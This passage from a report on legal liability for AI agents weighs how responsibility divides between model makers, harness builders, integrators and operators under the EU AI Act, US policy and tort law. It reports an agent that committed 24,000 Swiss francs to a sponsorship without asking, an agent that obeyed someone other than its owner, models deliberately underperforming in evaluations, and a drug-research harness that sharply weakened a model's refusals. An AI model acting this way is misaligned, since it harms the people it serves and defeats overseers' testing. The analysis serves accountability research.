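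Many changes to agents fall outside these rules. Letting the billing agent from the previous section push code without approval is the same kind of change as letting an agent send rejection letters without approval. But repairing billing software is not normally a high-risk use, so the billing agent never had a conformity assessment and the test for substantial modification does not apply.

Several small updates may together change a system substantially, even if none does so alone. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodic reassessments to catch this, but warns about the cost. He also describes a hospital where one vendor improves a system that scores patients' surgical risk, following an approved plan. Another vendor's alarm system uses those scores and was calibrated to the old ones, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The Act does not make clear who has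 modified what in this case.

The current division of duties fits general-purpose agents least well. Someone might give an agent access to a company's systems for office work, and the agent might start comparing job candidates as a step towards a broader goal. The rule on changed purpose assumes that a person chose the new purpose. Schnurr asks for guidance on whether the provider or the company using the agent should be responsible in such cases.

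When another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider has to help that firm. Since the Digital Omnibus, this help explicitly includes sharing technical documentation and known failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Firms that supply a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access they will give it. Article 25 exempts tools and components made publicly available under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. The maker of an open-weight model used in a recruiting agent may therefore need such an agreement with the agent's provider, even if the maker of the agent's open-source harness does not. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier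 that has forbidden high-risk use still has to sign one.

### What model makers must do about harnesses

The harness is partly the model maker's concern. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for meeting the Act's model duties, goes into more detail but covers only providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such firms. Endal and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among those that committed to the Code.

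The chapter applies to models, not systems, but under its recitals, signatories should consider the system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Its list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools and the level of human oversight.

Appendix 3.2 turns this into a duty to elicit the most from a model during a full risk assessment. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that it deliberately does badly. The appendix gives changes to scaffolding, tools and running time as examples of such methods. It also sets two minimum conditions:

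- The evaluation must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to the risk.
- It must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)".

To work out the expected use, a signatory looks at the systems it plans or is considering for the model. It also looks at systems that already use similar models, if it knows about them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. A company that knows its customers run its previous model as a coding agent is unlikely to meet this standard if it tests the new one only in a chat window.

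The chapter also calls for enough computing for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. It states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. These provisions address several of the faults that AISI and METR found in capability tests, such as small token budgets and broken harnesses.

But "equivalent" is open to interpretation. GLM-5.3 did harm far more often in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, though a reasonable evaluator might have called the two harnesses equivalent for coding. A signatory could in good faith test the model only in mini-SWE-agent and miss the problem in Codex. A harness released after the assessment might not have been foreseeable, although signatories also have to monitor their models after release. The chapter puts no duty on the independent firm that builds such a harness.

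Following the Code does not give a provider a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### Access before release in the United States

Recent federal action has also focused on models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the executive order disclaims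 any licensing requirement, but calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A framework triggered by a model's release would presumably not cover a new harness for a model already on sale, even if the harness made the model much more capable. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear which harnesses or token budgets the government's testers use.

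### Liability after an agent does harm

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains. That wording could cover the model maker, the harness builder and the company running the agent. The injured person must still establish a claim before any of them is liable.

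Srinivasan thinks AB 316 doesn't specify who loses the defence when agents from three companies interact. The phrase she quotes seems broad enough to deny all three the defence. Her stronger point is that the law gives courts no rule for dividing damages among the companies.

For the claim itself, the default in American law is negligence. The injured person has to show that the developer or user failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that courts can handle today's agents with adjusted versions of existing rules. One of those rules, the Learned Hand test, finds a lack of care only when a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

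`B < P × L`

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose having a person approve each push would cost the billing company $3,000 a year, and without approval there is a 2% chance each year that a push causes a $400,000 loss. The expected loss is $8,000 a year, which is more than the approval would cost, so leaving it out would be negligent under this test. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $2,000 and leaving it out would not be negligent. P can differ greatly between harnesses running the same model, so leaving out the same precaution can be negligent with one harness and not with another.

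Causation is often harder to prove, because a careful builder's agent might have done the same thing. Herbosch suggests borrowing the loss-of-chance rule from medical malpractice, which sets damages at the total harm multiplied by the probability that the fault caused it. Replays could supply that probability. In Anthropic's experiment, Mythos 5 stopped in 40% of runs when it was reminded of the permitted scope three turns before the harmful action, and in none without a reminder. If a builder had carelessly left out such a reminder and the harm came to $100,000, the damages would be $40,000. A court would first have to accept the rule, and also accept that the replays are a fair test of what would have happened.

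An injured person can also sue under product liability law, which has three relevant kinds of claim. A producer is liable for a manufacturing defect even without fault, but the term normally means a flaw in how the product was made, such as a faulty sensor. Herbosch says courts usually treat harmful AI output as a design defect, so the injured person must show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer. A developer can also be liable for failing to warn users about known risks. Herbosch would extend liability without fault to agents that perform badly because of poor training data.

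He places most of the responsibility on developers, who can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and some on users who understand a risk and ignore it. But he treats the developer as a single party that chooses both the training data and the safeguards. With a third-party harness, the model maker chooses the training data and the builder chooses many of the safeguards, including the approval rules. Under his argument, both bear some responsibility, but he doesn't say how to divide it between them.

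Product law has a doctrine for products whose parts are made by different companies. A harness builder that chooses one model and sells the finished agent looks much like a manufacturer that buys in a component. Srinivasan points out that the comparison weakens when one agent picks other agents at runtime. The first agent's developer may then count as the assembler of a product whose parts the developer never chose.

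Neither Srinivasan nor Herbosch cites a ruling that divides liability between a model maker and a harness builder. Herbosch wrote in December 2025, so his not citing one is weak evidence about what courts have decided since.

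## Should the model, the harness, the pair or the operator be held to account

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility across the whole chain of model provider, harness vendor, deploying company and human reviewer. Scholars have argued for each candidate, but they are partly answering different questions.

### Three meanings of the unit

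The "unit of accountability" can mean what evaluators test, what a record identifies, or who answers for harm, and the best unit depends on which is meant. Evaluators should test the configuration, because its behaviour can differ from that of the model alone. A record has to identify both the configuration and the particular run. A person or company has to answer for harm, because a configuration cannot pay damages or change its practices. In this last sense, "the model" means the firm that made it.

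Confusing these meanings can cost victims money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it. Depending on the method of calculation, in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than the company.

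### The four candidates

Every harness that runs a model uses the same weights, so a fix in training reaches all of them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a model that sometimes repeats personal data from its training set, a fault the maker can find and reduce far more easily than a customer can. Herbosch adds that the maker can spread the cost of safety over all its customers by including it in the price.

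Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that a language model's maker is less responsible for individual replies because it does not choose them, but still bears some responsibility. He compares the model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Whoever made the die chose the odds, though not any particular roll, and is responsible for the risks that come with those odds.

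But a harness can change those odds, so the maker's test results for the bare model may no longer apply. As Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, model makers also object that they cannot anticipate how customers will deploy a model and so cannot quantify the risk. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, finds the unforeseeability defence stronger when a third party has retrained the model and it behaves very differently. A harness can change behaviour just as much without changing the weights. Choi is much less persuaded by the argument that the model itself is an independent actor that breaks the link between its developer and the harm.

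Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, makes the strongest case for holding the harness to account. He uses Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems of independent parts in which no part can make commitments for another. Each part decides what to do with what it receives, so responsibility lies with the recipient. A model only returns text, so even an inappropriate reply has no effect until the harness acts on it.

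By the same reasoning, responsibility extends beyond the harness, and Burgess accepts this. He gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. His argument also works better for commands than for answers. A harness can block a command with a simple rule, but when the answer itself is harmful, the builder needs software that can recognise a dangerous answer among many harmless ones. Builders who reach the model through a provider's interface cannot retrain it or inspect it to see why it complied. These builders are also very numerous, some are volunteers, and some release new versions almost daily.

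The argument for holding the pair to account is that the model and harness produce the behaviour together. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose add-on skills each pass a safety review but break regulations when they run together. No one designed the combination, so reviewing each skill separately misses the fault.

Each company needs to test only the model-harness pairs it sells or uses, so the usual objection, that there are too many pairs to test, is less serious than it looks. Twenty models and twenty harnesses make 400 pairs, and if every harness changed significantly once a week, evaluators testing them all would face 400 new configurations a week before they varied any tools or permissions. Deciding who should be accountable for a pair is harder. The natural choice is whoever combined the model and harness. That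 may be a vendor selling a finished agent or a company that connects a model to a free harness.

The operator, the company or person running the agent, chooses the agent's job, gives it access and can switch it off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably amounts to control over it. Gabison and Xian point out that American law already requires people who delegate work to select an agent carefully and supervise it. Teichmann warns that if providers carried every duty, deployers might use AI recklessly on the grounds that the provider had certified it.

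But operators often know too little. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand their own use best but may be unaware of failure modes that firms earlier in the supply chain have found. An employee who approves an agent's actions can end up taking the blame for a system they barely control, because they are the nearest human. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Herbosch would therefore hold a doctor who knowingly relies on an error-prone tool more responsible than a passenger in a self-driving car.

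### Four questions for each candidate

Control, foresight and the cost of prevention are common tests of responsibility. A fourth is whether a rule would still work if companies rearranged the system's parts to avoid it.

| Who answers | What they control | What they can foresee | Cheapest prevention | How to dodge a rule aimed only at them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | training and built-in refusals | general kinds of misuse, but few particular harnesses | one fix for every harness, though retraining is costly | publish the weights and leave deployment to others |
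| Harness builder | instructions, tools and default permissions | risks of the intended use, but not the behaviour of future models | approval rules and filters | split the harness into plug-ins from several suppliers |
| Whoever joins the pair | the choice of combination | whatever a test of that combination would show | testing before use, or choosing another part | sell the harness empty, so that the customer adds the model |
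| Operator | the task, the access and the off switch | the local consequences of a mistake | narrower access and closer supervision | run the agent through a company with few assets |

No candidate does best on every question, and a rule aimed at only one of them gives the parties behind the others a reason to shift risk onto it. Choi calls a related tactic "liability arbitrage", in which AI companies outsource as much of the work as possible to contractors or reuse outside code. Companies can also try to shift risk through contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. It also notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, which makes splitting up a product less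 useful for avoiding liability.

Teichmann's own list includes control, foreseeability and capability, and adds benefit, so that those who profit from AI should bear the burden in proportion. Benefit matters most for free harnesses. A volunteer who publishes one may control the instructions that caused the harm but earn nothing from them, while the model provider charges for every request.

### One harness and two models

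Suppose a laboratory runs the DrugAgent harness with GPT-5.2. An employee asks it how to make a compound more toxic and uses the answer to injure a colleague. The employee is the obvious wrongdoer, but the colleague may also want to sue the companies that made the answer available.

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72% but left the newer GPT-6-Luna's at 4%, so the harness alone doesn't explain the increase. GPT-5.2 alone doesn't explain it either, since it explicitly refused 98.7% of direct requests but only 18.7% of requests made through DrugAgent.

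The interaction is the harness's effect on one model minus its effect on the other:

`(72 − 2) − (4 − 4) = 70 points`

The whole increase therefore comes from combining the model with the harness. Removing the harness or replacing the model would probably have prevented the harmful answer, so each is a cause under the law's "but-for" test. That test provides no way to split the damages.

Hu and colleagues offer a formula that might. They define the causal contribution of a party p as the probability of the harm ω given what happened (τ), minus its probability if p's decisions were removed or neutralised (τ₋ₚ):

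`κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]`

Using the measured rates as rough probabilities, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without DrugAgent, the rate falls from 72% to 2%, so the harness builder's contribution is 70 points.
2. With GPT-6-Luna in place of GPT-5.2, it falls from 72% to 4%, so the model maker's contribution is 68 points.
3. These add up to 138 points, nearly twice the rate they are meant to explain, because each includes the interaction.
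4. Scaling them to add up to 100% gives the harness builder 51% and the model maker 49%.

The even split depends on the choice of replacement model. GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 50% of the requests in DrugAgent. With GPT-5.5 as the replacement, the model maker's contribution drops to 22 points and the harness builder's share rises to 76%, even though the incident is the same. The formula takes the replacement model as an input, so a court would first have to decide what a careful model maker would have offered at the time.

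Asking the four questions gives a more practical answer. Three parties shared control. The builder wrote the harness's instructions and routing, OpenAI trained the model to refuse, and the laboratory put the two together. Nobody yet knows which part of DrugAgent weakened the refusals, so nobody can point to a specific fault in its code.

DrugAgent's developers published their paper in 2024, before GPT-5.2 existed, so they could not have tested the two together beforehand, which counts in their favour. OpenAI could foresee that some harnesses would weaken refusals, but could hardly have foreseen that this one would weaken them this much. The laboratory could have found out by repeating the direct test, which takes only 150 answers. Once Lee and colleagues published their results, all three could have known, so a choice that was excusable before publication might be negligent afterwards.

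The easiest prevention was probably to switch DrugAgent from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6-Luna. The switch would not have reduced accuracy, at least on a set of 50 graduate-level science questions, where DrugAgent scored 28% with GPT-5.2 and 54% with GPT-6-Luna. But a fix for this pair does not prove that GPT-6-Luna is safe in every harness. The adaptive attack still succeeded far more often against GPT-6-Luna in the other science harnesses than against the model alone.

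The builder could also have sent each request to the bare model first and stopped if the model refused. Nobody has tested this in DrugAgent. This check should catch most plain requests, but it would be weak against the adaptive attack, which succeeded more than half the time on GPT-5.2 even without a harness.

The laboratory seems the right party to test this configuration and the first that should answer for it, because it alone knew which two parts it was joining. A rule that held only DrugAgent's developers liable would be easy to evade, because the laboratory could copy their prompts into its own harness, and holding only OpenAI liable would give the laboratory no reason to test the pair or change the model. If it had bought a finished agent with GPT-5.2 inside, the vendor would have been in the laboratory's position. In either case, a model maker or harness builder that neglected its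 own duties should still bear some of the responsibility.

### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Several proposals match duties to what each party controls and can foresee. Under Teichmann's scheme, the model maker tests for general hazards before release, the integrator (the firm that builds the model into a product) checks it for the intended use, and the deployer monitors it in use. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would hold the agent's provider responsible for missing logs and for anything the agent does outside its authorised scope. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning.

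Hilbert's version has five layers: the training objective, training itself, deployment, the user's prompts, and care after deployment. At each layer he asks whose intention shaped the conduct, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how much responsibility that party bears. The more specific a party's intention was about the harmful output, the more responsibility it bears. If a downstream firm strips out a model's safeguards, the developer's share falls and the deployer's rises. The scheme is less useful for harnesses because it puts system prompts, guardrails and the choice of audience in the same deployment layer, even though with a third-party harness one company may write the system prompts and another choose the audience.

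Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts work from the agent's log. For each harmful step, a court would ask four questions:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of logged subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

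Yao applies them to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but is generally not liable for the methods. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

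If no logged chain connects the user's goal to the harm, Yao compares the agent to an employee who has abandoned the job for some business of their own. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

This approach depends on good logs, which are often controlled by the company most likely to face a claim. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging, so a company could not protect itself by recording less. Even a perfect log records only what happened. In the laboratory case, it would contain DrugAgent's instructions and GPT-5.2's answer, but it would not show that GPT-6-Luna would probably have answered differently. Establishing that the model and harness interacted to produce the result also requires comparison runs. Yao also tends to name the developer and deployer together, which does not settle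 how to divide responsibility between the model maker and the harness builder.

Other proposals ease the victim's burden of proof. When an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, Hilbert would presume the system defective unless the company showed that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For harms with many contributors, he suggests borrowing from American rules on cleaning up toxic waste, under which each contributor owes its share unless it proves otherwise. The EU considered presuming a causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm, but Herbosch notes that it did not adopt the idea.

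Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability, but only for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This rule lets a victim collect the full award from any one of the parties at fault. In their example, a victim who is 1% at fault loses $100,000. One defendant is also 1% at fault, and a poorer defendant is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the first defendant alone. This protects victims when the party most at fault cannot pay, but it could ruin a small harness builder over a minor mistake.

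They let a model's developer and its deployer divide liability by contract, since both are usually corporations that can negotiate. Gabison and Xian also see a role for contracts, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default. Neither proposal fits a free harness well, because someone who downloads one typically accepts a standard licence without negotiating.

Lee and colleagues want developers to repeat safety tests whenever the model, system instructions, tools or orchestration change, and to test the bare model alongside the agent to measure what the harness adds. Hu and colleagues go further and want no new component to run with the others until someone has tested how it changes each party's causal contribution. A full evaluation after every update is unrealistic for a harness with several releases a week. The 150-answer test is small enough to repeat, but a clean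 result on 50 requests is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, and the test does not cover adaptive attacks.

The standard of care determines how much testing a court would demand. Choi suggests that AI developers might fit the standard for doctors, who are judged by whether they followed an accepted practice in their field. If the accepted practice were to test only the bare model, a builder who did just that could escape liability for a failure like DrugAgent's. Under ordinary negligence law, the builder could still be liable, because a court can find a whole industry's precautions inadequate.

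### Can everyone be responsible without nobody being responsible?

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent carried out a request from someone who was not its owner. Blame could fall on the requester, the agent, the developers who gave it unrestricted shell access, and the provider that trained a susceptible model. Each human party could blame the others. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many hands problem" and argue that making providers disclose information to one another does not adequately solve it.

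One reply is that duties, unlike damages, do not have to add up to 100%. A model maker can have a full duty to train against misuse while the laboratory has a full duty to test its configuration. A breach by the model maker does not excuse a breach by the laboratory. Teichmann's stage-by-stage assessments work this way, so no party can claim the harm was someone else's concern.

Hu and colleagues build a similar guarantee into their formula for shares. Any party that contributed to a harm it could reasonably have foreseen gets a share above zero, however complicated the system. The remainder goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not. But the formula fixes only the ratio between the parties' shares, not the size of the remainder, so two tribunals could accept the same evidence and one could assign institutions 10% while the other assigned them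 90%. A large institutional share would be little use to an injured person unless some institution paid it.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticizes existing rules for going no further than the model, and proposes tracing responsibility to the many people whose judgment shaped it. That may be right about moral responsibility, but it would add still more parties to a claim for damages.

Joint and several liability is the more useful reply for victims, because they can recover the full award from any one solvent defendant while the companies argue over their shares. If every defendant is insolvent, the victim needs insurance or a compensation fund. Hilbert points to the American vaccine fund, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Joint liability would also protect victims from some of the misplaced blame in the mock-jury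 experiment. If jurors shifted blame from the AI to a user who couldn't pay, the victim would not receive less. Blame shifted to the victim would still reduce the award, because courts deduct the victim's own share.
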